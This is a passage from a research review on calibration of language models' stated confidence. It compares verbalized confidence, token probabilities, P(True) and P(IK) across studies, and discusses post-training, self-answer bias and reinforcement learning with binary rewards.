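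On Multi-answer, only the verbalized numbers got below the mark. This is the best result in the paper, but the answer logit was a weak comparison there. When asked to name any number smaller than 621, GPT-3 has hundreds of right answers to choose from. The one it picks, say 518, can have a low probability even if GPT-3 would never get the question wrong. This is the paraphrase problem again, with different right answers in place of different wordings. The indirect logit avoids this problem because it measures only whether 518 is a right answer, yet it did no better than the constant baseline. Lin and colleagues think it probably overfitted. Their rule for stopping early relied on the difference between group labels and individual outcomes, so they could not use it for the indirect logit, which was trained on individual outcomes.

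On Multiply-divide, the verbalized numbers did badly. Their MSE was about the same as the constant baseline's and well above that of both logit methods, and their MAD was the worst of the four. Lin and colleagues write that verbalized probabilities generalize "reasonably well" to both test sets. They add that the constant should be hard to beat on Multiply-divide, because its questions are only slightly harder than the training questions. That's a fair point about the constant, but it doesn't explain why untrained token probabilities predicted GPT-3's errors better than the confidence it had learned to write. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Lin, Hilton and Evans announced the paper, had expected the reverse pattern, since the model could have guessed the difficulty of Multiply-divide questions from the number of digits.

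### Too little confidence on easier questions

The median accuracy on a sub-task was 21% in Add-subtract, the training set, and 65% in Multi-answer, a test set. To stay calibrated on Multi-answer, the model had to state much higher confidence levels than most of those in its training data. It did not raise them enough, so it was underconfident. Its calibration was much better on the training tasks.

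The training labels explain much of this. Accuracy on the Add-subtract sub-tasks was most often close to zero, so low percentages were the most common labels. Lin and colleagues also suspect that the model writes a number such as "96%" only if that exact number occurred in training.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Multiply-divide as the training set, which differs even more from Multi-answer. On Multi-answer, the MSE of the verbalized numbers rose from 22.0 to 36.3, and their MAD rose from 16.4 to 40.7. Lin and colleagues also describe this as reasonable generalization, and say that verbalized probability outperformed the other methods on Multi-answer. It did by MSE, though the numbers only narrowly beat the answer logit (36.3 against 37.4), and by MAD they were slightly worse than the constant baseline (39.5). The five-word version did better, with an MSE of 30.5 and a MAD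 of 30.2. Lin and colleagues explain that confidence above 50% is rare among the Multiply-divide labels but appropriate for most Multi-answer tasks. On Add-subtract, which was closer in difficulty to the new training set, the MAD was only 9.9 for numbers and 6.8 for words.

So the model learns, in part, how hard its training questions are overall. It is likely to be underconfident on new questions that are easier than those, and may well be overconfident on harder ones.

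A count of high-confidence errors would reveal only overconfidence. The constant baseline gives every answer a confidence of about 26%, so it makes no high-confidence errors at a threshold of 90%, or even 30%. Yet its confidence on Multi-answer is 31 points too low, and a user who trusted it would spend time checking hundreds of right answers. Lin and colleagues set no threshold for high-confidence errors and relied on MSE and MAD, which penalize underconfidence as much as overconfidence. With the five-word version, the count would also depend heavily on the threshold. The top word counts as 90%, so every wrong answer with that word would be a high-confidence error at a threshold of 90%, but none would be at 95%.

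### What GPT-3 might have learned

Lin and colleagues argue that the verbalized numbers are not just the answer logit in another form, since the two performed very differently on Multi-answer and their errors on the Multiply-divide sub-tasks were only moderately correlated. This is convincing, though the model would have done better on Multiply-divide if it had learned to write out its answer logit.

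GPT-3 might also have learned a rule of thumb, such as that large numbers make a question hard. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the same labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format as inputs. They also trained a linear probe, which predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs whether an answer is right. Its input was an embedding of each question and answer, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to judge how similar texts are.

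Their comparison with these two models gives different figures for verbalized confidence than their main results do: an MSE of 29.0 instead of 22.0 on Multi-answer, and 12.7 instead of 15.5 on Multiply-divide. They don't explain the difference, but the new figures are identical to those in their appendix for the five-word version. The main results use numbers, while this comparison evidently uses words. Here are both versions side by side:

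| Source of confidence | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized numbers | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Verbalized words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Logistic regression on simple features | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe on the embedding | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

Results depend on whether the model states its confidence in words or numbers. Words score better than both alternatives on every measure, though only slightly better than the logistic regression on Multi-answer by MSE. Numbers score clearly better than both alternatives on Multi-answer, but on Multiply-divide they score worse than the probe on both MSE and MAD, and slightly worse than the logistic regression on MAD. Words and numbers differ by 7 points of MSE on Multi-answer, a larger gap than the one between words and either alternative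 there, although Lin and colleagues say the two perform similarly.

The logistic regression was also a weak baseline on new kinds of question. It had learned how hard addition and subtraction are, which doesn't help it predict how hard it is to name a prime. Its features did not include a better rule of thumb, such as "questions with many right answers are easy". In their slides, Lin and colleagues give a careful answer to whether GPT-3 uses simple heuristics: "Not for heuristics we tested."

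Lin et al. favour the explanation that GPT-3 already had internal features related to its chance of being right, and that training taught it to express them. They support this with the linear probe and a prompting experiment.

The probe predicted errors on Multiply-divide slightly better than the constant baseline by MSE (14.0 against 15.3) but worse by MAD (14.2 against 8.5). On Multi-answer it was only a little better than the constant on both measures. This is weak evidence that the embedding contains information about GPT-3's errors. The embedding also represents the text of the question, so the probe may just recognize hard kinds of question. Mielke and colleagues' calibrator had the same problem.

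For the prompting experiment, Lin and colleagues put up to 50 Add-subtract examples with confidence labels into the prompt, instead of fine-tuning GPT-3, and had it state its confidence for a new question. They drew new examples for each question because GPT-3 tended to copy the last example when the set was fixed. With few examples, its confidence was visibly uncalibrated. Calibration began to improve at 25 examples, and with 50 GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model.

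This is better evidence than the probe. Fifty examples can cover fewer than half of the 109 Add-subtract sub-tasks and none of the test tasks, so GPT-3 could hardly have learned from them alone which questions it gets wrong, and must already have had some sense of difficulty. However, the confidence in this experiment was not purely verbal, because the researchers averaged the values of the five most probable confidence tokens, weighted by probability, which requires access to token probabilities. They acknowledge that this is "less in the spirit of" verbalized probability. For the fine-tuned models, averaging gave much the same results as taking the single most probable token, except that it lowered the MSE for confidence given in words on Multi-answer from 29.0 to 26.0. They report that the difference is larger with few examples in the prompt.

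### Other subjects, other models and better labels

Lin and colleagues suggested trying other subjects, other models, longer answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for good output instead of a label to copy. In their slides, they also suggested using stated uncertainty to make decisions. Researchers have since worked on most of these ideas. The only comment about forecasting in the LessWrong discussion of their post is a guess that fine-tuning on simple arithmetic would not help a model predict real events.

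Outside arithmetic, questions usually don't come already sorted into sub-tasks. In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) automatically clustered questions with similar embeddings and labelled each question with the model's accuracy on its cluster. They used these labels to train a separate, smaller model to predict whether GPT-3.5 or Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, would answer correctly. On trivia questions answered by GPT-3.5, cluster labels gave a Brier score of 0.12 and an ECE of 0.06, while right-or-wrong labels gave 0.14 for both. Part of the higher ECE may come from how they trained on the right-or-wrong labels. They weighted right and wrong answers to count equally overall, although GPT-3.5 was right 85% of the time, and such weighting pulls the predicted probabilities away from the real frequencies.

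Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used a labeling method that could avoid the problem with 10 × 10. They asked the model each training question several times and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. Then they grouped questions by this consistency and labeled each question with its group's accuracy. An easy multiplication that the model always answers the same way would no longer share a label with the hard ones. The conversion to accuracy was essential because consistency alone overstated the model's accuracy. On new questions from the training subjects, GPT-4.1-mini models trained on raw consistency had ECEs of 0.23 to 0.40, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for those trained on the converted labels.

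They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on academic multiple-choice questions, mathematical word problems and trivia, then tested them on subjects absent from training. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini:

| Test set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
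| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The model got better at separating right from wrong answers on all three sets, and its calibration improved in medicine and law. Its calibration got worse on TruthfulQA, which may be the same problem GPT-3 had on Multi-answer. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini's confidence on the training subjects clustered around 90%, with ECEs of 0.41 to 0.75, so it got at most about half of those questions right. If its confidence was similar on TruthfulQA, an ECE of 0.10 implies that it got most of those questions right. Training on hard questions would then have made it too cautious on an easier set.

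Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, followed the indirect logit approach instead, training open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to assign a probability to their answer being right. A thousand graded answers were enough to beat methods without such training. They also tested whether these estimates affect how people use a model's answers, a step toward the work on decisions that Lin and colleagues had in mind. Other researchers kept to written confidence. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Verbalize Well-Defined Notions of Uncertainty?*, trained models to state confidence in an answer's meaning. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* describes supervised training that teaches models to hedge in words.

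### Whether calibrated confidence is honest

Lin and colleagues' larger purpose, beyond getting useful percentages, was to make models more honest. They call a model honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally, and does not misrepresent any of it. Such a model could reveal a false belief or a harmful goal to the people responsible for it. They claim that calibration on diverse questions is evidence that a model's stated confidence is honest.

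Lin et al. acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person, without having that person's beliefs. They reply that this seems unlikely for GPT-3 if its confidence is well calibrated on diverse questions. They also argue that GPT-3 cannot have copied human confidence, because different sums are hard for people and for GPT-3.

That rules out imitating people, but GPT-3 could still be imitating its training labels. Each label records how often GPT-3 got that kind of question right. A person or another model could learn from these labels to attach "61%" to the right kind of subtraction without looking inside GPT-3. The resulting estimates would be well calibrated on questions like those in training, but would not provide information about GPT-3's internal state.

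Later experiments make this a serious possibility. Ulmer and colleagues' smaller model predicted the larger model's errors fairly well from the question alone, though it did better when it also saw the answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that capable models can learn to estimate other models' uncertainty without information about their internals, which they say challenges earlier work linking good uncertainty estimates to self-knowledge. A direct test for GPT-3 would have been to train a different model of similar ability on GPT-3's labels. If that model had matched GPT-3 on the test sets, there would be no reason to think GPT-3 had special access to its own uncertainty.

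The Multi-answer results and the prompting experiment do support Lin and colleagues. GPT-3's confidence carried some information about whether its answers were right on kinds of question it had not seen in training, which a table of past accuracies cannot provide. But a general sense of which sums are hard would be enough to produce this result, and that is knowledge about arithmetic as much as about GPT-3.

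The multiply-divide results count against Lin et al., because their definition asks a model to communicate *everything* it represents internally. GPT-3's token probabilities predicted its errors on this task with an MSE of 10.4, compared with 15.5 for the confidence it wrote. Whatever token probabilities represent, GPT-3 had information about its errors that it did not put into words.

If training teaches a model to report an internal sense of confidence, the model should also get better at saying which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. When Steyvers and colleagues tested this, GPT-4.1-mini's numerical confidence improved but its comparisons did not. Training it to compare questions did not improve its numerical confidence either. They conclude that the model learned two separate routines rather than two ways of expressing a single sense of uncertainty. Training GPT-4.1-mini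 on both tasks together improved both, but Llama 3.1 70B was worse at comparing new questions after joint training than after training on comparisons alone.

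## Asking a model for its confidence without training it

Mielke and colleagues trained a calibrator, and Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 itself. Most people who use a language model can do neither, so researchers have also tested simply asking a model how sure it is. Their results range from encouraging to very poor. Much of the disagreement comes from which questions they use, how they word the request and what they compare the confidence with.

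### Asking whether an answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Nearly all their experiments used base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

Kadavath and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions. The prompt labeled the options (A), (B) and so on, and the researchers read off the probability of each letter, which avoids the paraphrase problem because every option is a single letter. The largest models were well calibrated across BIG Bench, a large collection of tests, and calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration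 both got much worse, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Comparing the given options is apparently easier for a model than deciding whether any of them is right.

Open questions require the second kind of judgment. Kadavath and colleagues first had the model answer a question at temperature 1, which draws each token with the probability the model gives it. They then showed the model the question and its answer, labelled as a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". Lin and colleagues' indirect logit uses the same idea, but with fine-tuning.

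They tried it on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematical word problems and programming. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50% for typical answers. With 20 examples from the same test, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than answers in general. The examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. So the model could already rank its answers fairly well, and it mostly learned from the examples which probabilities to assign them. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less on tasks with long answers.

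P(True) requires access to token probabilities and, to be well calibrated, graded examples from the same kind of task.

Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size were better at judging smaller models' answers than their own. They suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between plausible and implausible, or that the model may be overconfident about them. The second explanation was hard to test on these base models because they have no explicit way to tell which text they wrote. It became testable with chatbots, whose input labels who wrote each message.

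### Asking whether the model knows, before it answers

Kadavath and colleagues' other measure, P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it knows the answer. This measure involves training, but it belongs here because later work on untrained models repeatedly refers to it.

For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and checked them. If 20 were right, the training set got 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a new output to the model and trained it, together with the rest of the model, to predict the label. With a predicted probability $p$, the total loss on this question is

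$$-\bigl(20\ln p+10\ln(1-p)\bigr)$$

which is lowest at $p=20/30$, so the model does best by predicting its own success rate. Lin and colleagues gave a whole sub-task one label, but here each question has its own.

The success rate does not always measure knowledge. Owain Evans, one of Lin's co-authors, pointed out that a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could reach a P(IK) of about 0.75 by picking numbers at random.

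On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated. These are the 52-billion-parameter model's results after training on trivia only, and after training on the first four tasks together:

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
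| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

A model can rank questions well by confidence and still be poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, a model trained only on trivia was very good at separating the sums it could do from those it couldn't, yet its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic. On story completion it gave everything low confidence, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. On new tasks it was mostly underconfident, like GPT-3 on Lin and colleagues' Multi-answer questions. Training on more tasks improved calibration on GSM8K, which was not one of them, but the model's remaining error there was overconfidence.

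P(IK) might mostly measure how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this particular model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of similar ability with different training data and had each predict both its own success and the other's. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own. They also trained models on each other's labels, which is close to the test that was missing for GPT-3, and found that models did slightly better when trained on their own labels. So P(IK) contained some information specific to the model, though apparently most of it was not. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a correct hint or a document with the answer.

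They considered letting the model write its confidence as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, but dropped the idea after early experiments showed no major gains. They still thought it was worth returning to.

### What chat training does to token probabilities

Companies turn a base model into a chatbot by post-training it. The model usually first imitates good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from people's judgments of which of two answers is better, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

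In a brief experiment with RLHF versions of their models, Kadavath and colleagues found token probabilities that looked very badly calibrated. They could largely repair them by changing the temperature $T$, which turns the probability $p_i$ of each option into

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With two options and $T=2.5$, the value they used, 95% and 5% become about 76% and 24%. The same answer remains more likely, but by a smaller margin. One temperature worked for three different tests, so most of the damage seems to have been a uniform exaggeration of confidence. They warn that more intensive training might cause damage that no temperature can undo.

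OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had made GPT-4's token probabilities less well calibrated. Other researchers have since found the same effect in models they could examine themselves. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. Only the last was significantly miscalibrated. Base training and supervised fine-tuning both use a proper scoring rule, but the preference method doesn't. The paper measures calibration over meanings rather than exact wordings. By this measure, even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

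Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect of post-training on six newer open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on MMLU, which has four-option questions from 57 subjects. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13. Putting the question in the chat format that users normally see added another 0.03 to ECE. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

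### Two papers from 2023

The internal probabilities of chatbots in 2023 had therefore got worse, and users often couldn't see them anyway. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether the confidence a chatbot states in writing was better. Their basic prompt asks for the model's best guess and the probability that it is right, from 0.0 to 1.0, and forbids any other text. In a variant, the model gives its four best guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers keep the guess with the highest probability. They based the variant on psychology research which found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

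For comparison, they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. This stands in for the model's own probability, which most of the companies didn't reveal. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ (science exams), and all 817 from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Each cell below gives the ECE for the ten samples, then for one written guess, then for four:

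| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

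With four guesses, the written probabilities did better than the samples in every comparison, often by half or more, even though nobody had trained these models for the task. Claude 1, an older model, gained much less.

Tian and colleagues also let the models choose from a list of phrases such as "Almost certain" and "Likely". They converted the phrases to numbers using either a survey of 123 people or the share of answers with each phrase that were correct on a separate set of questions. Using the share of correct answers brought GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA down to 0.082. GPT-4's choice of phrase therefore helped predict whether its answer was correct, but the phrases did not match the probabilities people assign to them.

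Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reached a much gloomier conclusion a month later. Their basic prompt was similar: "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer." They tested five models on eight data sets covering common sense, arithmetic, dates, counting objects, law and business ethics:

| Model | Average ECE | Average AUROC | ECE on GSM8K |
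|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175B) | 0.520 | 0.513 | 0.827 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 | 0.760 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 | 0.718 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 | 0.660 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 | 0.310 |

Most of the stated confidence values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. GPT-4 was clearly the best of the five models, but its AUROC of 0.63 was not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

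The two papers disagree much more in their conclusions than in their data. Tian and colleagues compared written confidence with the same model's sampled probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues asked whether written confidence is good in absolute terms. On the harder questions in Tian and colleagues' tests, the confidence written with a single guess was better than sampling but still poor. GPT-3.5's ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.389, about the same as its average of 0.377 in Xiong and colleagues' paper.

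The choice of questions explains most of the remaining differences. If a model states about 90% confidence on every question, its ECE is roughly the gap between 0.9 and its accuracy. That gap is close to zero on a test where the model gets nearly everything right, and very large on GSM8K if it must answer without working anything out. When Xiong and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, its ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.660 to 0.101, but its AUROC was only 0.548. With the same instruction, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the questions right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was therefore 0.064, the share of questions it got wrong, but its confidence could not be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

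Some of Tian and colleagues' gains have a similar limit. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's written probabilities had a much lower ECE than confidence estimated from samples (0.024 against 0.078), but they were slightly worse at ordering the answers. The score for ordering is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are discarded, and it was 0.937 for a single written guess and 0.950 for the samples. On TruthfulQA, the written probabilities also improved the ordering, from 0.462 to 0.622.

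Both papers also tested ways to improve the prompt. Asking GPT-3.5 for several guesses worked well in both, but the average ECE was still 0.178 on Xiong and colleagues' harder questions. In another of their prompts, the model states its confidence in each step of its reasoning, and the researchers multiply the values. Ten steps at 95% give about 60%, so the product falls as steps are added, even if the model's confidence in each one is high. For GPT-4, the most reliable improvement came from asking about the answer in a separate chat. No prompt was best in every case, and none was very good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

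Sampling was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reason through each question five times and used the agreement among its answers as the confidence score. This raised the average AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730, and the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.548 to 0.927. Tian and colleagues found instead that written confidence beat agreement, but they mainly measured calibration. On calibration, Xiong and colleagues found hardly any difference between five samples (0.187) and several written guesses (0.178). The type of question probably matters too, because calculation errors tend to vary from sample to sample, while a model that has learned a false fact can repeat it every time.

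### Later checks on small and medium-sized models

By 2026, researchers had repeated such tests on newer models and had begun to ask how much the results depend on the way they measure. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports results for five models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question, the models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. They got only 16% to 29% of the questions right, which left a lot of room for overconfidence. On four easier tests, written confidence was about as well calibrated as token probability, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

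The difficulty of MMLU-Pro doesn't fully explain the gap, though. On the same questions, the models' token probabilities were 25 to 60 points lower than their written confidence. Mistral 7B's ECE was 0.125 using token probabilities and 0.707 using its written confidence. The models spread their probability over several options, as they should on questions they couldn't answer, but still stated fairly high confidence.

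Karmakar and Chatterjee also show how easily an evaluation can make models appear to fail. On a set of science questions, they asked the models to reason first, but the grading program still took the first character of the output as the answer, so it read the "T" of "The" as a wrong answer. Average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%, and regrading the same outputs restored nearly all of it. With such a grader, even perfectly calibrated confidence would look far too high. The models also didn't always state a confidence that the program could read. With one paraphrase of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable number in only 0.2% of cases on a test of film reviews, so an average over the readable cases would not cover the other 99.8%.

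Even on the same answers, either written confidence or token probability can come out ahead. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* covers five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four data sets, for 20 combinations. The researchers kept each answer, its written confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they computed its token probability. In one version this text was the bare question, and in another it was the full prompt that had produced the answer, which was Tian and colleagues' request for a guess and a probability.

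The answers had an average per-token probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. The AUROC of this probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of the written confidence stayed at 0.702. So written confidence ranked the answers better than token probability did after the bare question, but worse after the full prompt, although the answers and written confidence were the same in both comparisons. The signal with the better ECE changed in 8 of the 20 combinations. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt, and the shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

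Both readings are defensible, but they measure different things. With the bare question, the token probability is the chance that the model gives the answer in exactly those words without being told to be brief, so probability is again split among paraphrases. The full prompt asks for a short guess, so less probability goes to longer ways of giving the same answer. For judging a chatbot's answers by their token probabilities, it seems more natural to use the prompt that produced the answers. A paper that reports only "token probability" doesn't make clear which of the two it compared.

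The confidence numbers that models write are hard to evaluate because they take so few different values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on a data set of film reviews, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. Suppose we want to discard the least confident 10% of answers. If the lowest values cover 5% of the answers and the next value covers 40%, the scores don't determine which of those 40% to drop. Some researchers draw a straight line between the points they can measure, as if the model had ranked the answers within each group. Others assume no improvement until the whole group is dropped. According to Merdjanovska and colleagues, this choice alone can move a method based on sampling between first and last place.

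They rightly prefer the second convention, because the first credits a model with distinctions it didn't make. They also propose getting finer scores by weighting each digit the model might have written by its token probability. Lin and colleagues had done something similar with GPT-3's five most probable confidence tokens. Such weighting works well, but only for people who can see token probabilities.

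Such clumps also make a count of high-confidence errors depend heavily on the threshold, as GPT-3's five confidence words did.

These results may not hold for larger models. The gap of 60 to 78 points comes from models that fit on a single graphics card, and in 2023 GPT-4 was already much better calibrated than the smaller models tested beside it. The strongest current systems may be better still. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense searched recent technical reports and found no calibration results, which suggests that the developers of these systems will not settle the question soon.

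### Confidence in an answer because it is one's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model is overconfident about an answer because the answer is its own. They showed a chat model the same question and answer in two versions and asked for its confidence each time. The answer appeared in the model's own turn in one version and in the user's message in the other.

All six models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for written percentages and 27 for phrases from "very low" to "very high". The difference also varied widely between models. For written percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points in Qwen3 30B, which suggests that size alone does not remove the effect.

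As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This only requires changing the prompt, and it lowered ECE by an average of 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. However, they asked about all four options of every question, so three quarters of the answers the models rated were wrong, and almost anything that lowers confidence improves calibration on such a set. A user normally asks about the answer the model actually gave, and Qwen3 30B got 83% of the MMLU questions right. If it writes 95% for its chosen answers and the new framing lowers that by 35 points, its confidence goes from 12 points above its accuracy to 23 points below. The experiment shows convincingly that the bias exists, but the remedy still needs to be tested on answers the models chose.

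The same design makes the overall error look larger than it would in ordinary use. The chat models' written percentages had ECEs of 0.41 to 0.71, where a model that wrote 100% every time would get 0.75. Even the base models, whose token probabilities were well calibrated, had ECEs of 0.17 to 0.52 for their written percentages. Written confidence was therefore already poorly calibrated before post-training, and post-training made it worse.

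Two earlier findings fit this bias. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the prompt that helped GPT-4 most consistently asked for its confidence in a separate chat, where the answer no longer appears in the model's own turn. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* reports that models favor their own wrong answers even when they aren't told whose answer they are rating. In that experiment, stated confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

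### Where the high number comes from

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They worked mainly with two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

To trace the number back through the network, they needed a quantity they could compute before the model writes anything. They took the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities, and compared those for a set $H$ of high numbers (70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99) with those for a set $L$ of low ones (0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30):

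$$D=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c\in H} z_c-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c\in L} z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of the first token of the number $c$. A high $D$ means the model is about to state a high confidence.

Next, Zhao and colleagues took questions the model had got wrong and replaced its answer with the right one, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. Confidence rose in some cases but fell sharply in others, where the model had been highly confident in its own wrong answer and was much less confident in the right one. They used these cases to find out which components caused the difference.

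The components were few and mostly in the middle and later layers. In Qwen they were nearly all MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each position in the text separately. In Llama they also included two attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. The components were much the same on all three data sets. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components were enough to reproduce most of the effect on $D$, and cutting those connections removed 74% to 79% of the effect. A check on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen suggested a similar location.

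On PopQA, a set of factual questions, replacing the output of the ten most important components with a fixed average lowered Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. A model that is right 20% of the time and always writes 20% would score about the same, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Giving these components the same output for every question could easily push a model towards stating the same confidence every time. Shifting the components' output by an adjustable amount, a gentler method, gave a higher ECE (0.063) at medium strength but a better Brier score (0.146), which suggests that it preserved more of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

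Zhao and colleagues stress that $D$ tracks the confidence a model is about to state, not how uncertain it is. Their experiment shows where the high number arises, but it can't show whether the model holds a better estimate elsewhere. Karmakar and Chatterjee's results suggest that some models do, since on questions the models mostly got wrong, their token probabilities were far lower than the confidence they stated. Models can also express such information without being asked for a percentage. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiment, the models tended to volunteer "I don't know" on the questions for which their hidden states predicted failure.

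## Rewarding a model for accurate confidence

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reward is usually 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program can check the answers.

This reward doesn't depend on how confident the model says it is. Suppose a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. Guessing scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model does best by always guessing. Adding "I'm certain" doesn't lower its score, because a wrong answer scores 0 either way. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this reward encourages overconfident guessing.

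That explains why RLVR doesn't correct overconfidence, but not why it would increase it. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, suggest that training keeps shifting probability towards whichever options score above average, so even a slightly better option ends up with a probability close to 1. Their experiment only weakly supports this. When they gave the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B more reinforcement learning, the ECE of its token probabilities fell from 0.163 to 0.135, partly because its accuracy rose. But the model had already been through reinforcement learning, which may have caused much of its overconfidence before the experiment began. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a clearer effect on mathematical tests, where the models' ECE started above 0.3 and RLVR made them more overconfident.

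Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, argue that penalizing all wrong answers equally can let overconfident errors persist. Training can accidentally make one wrong line of reasoning much more likely, yet that line gets the same penalty as any other. They propose a larger penalty for wrong answers whose probability has risen during training.

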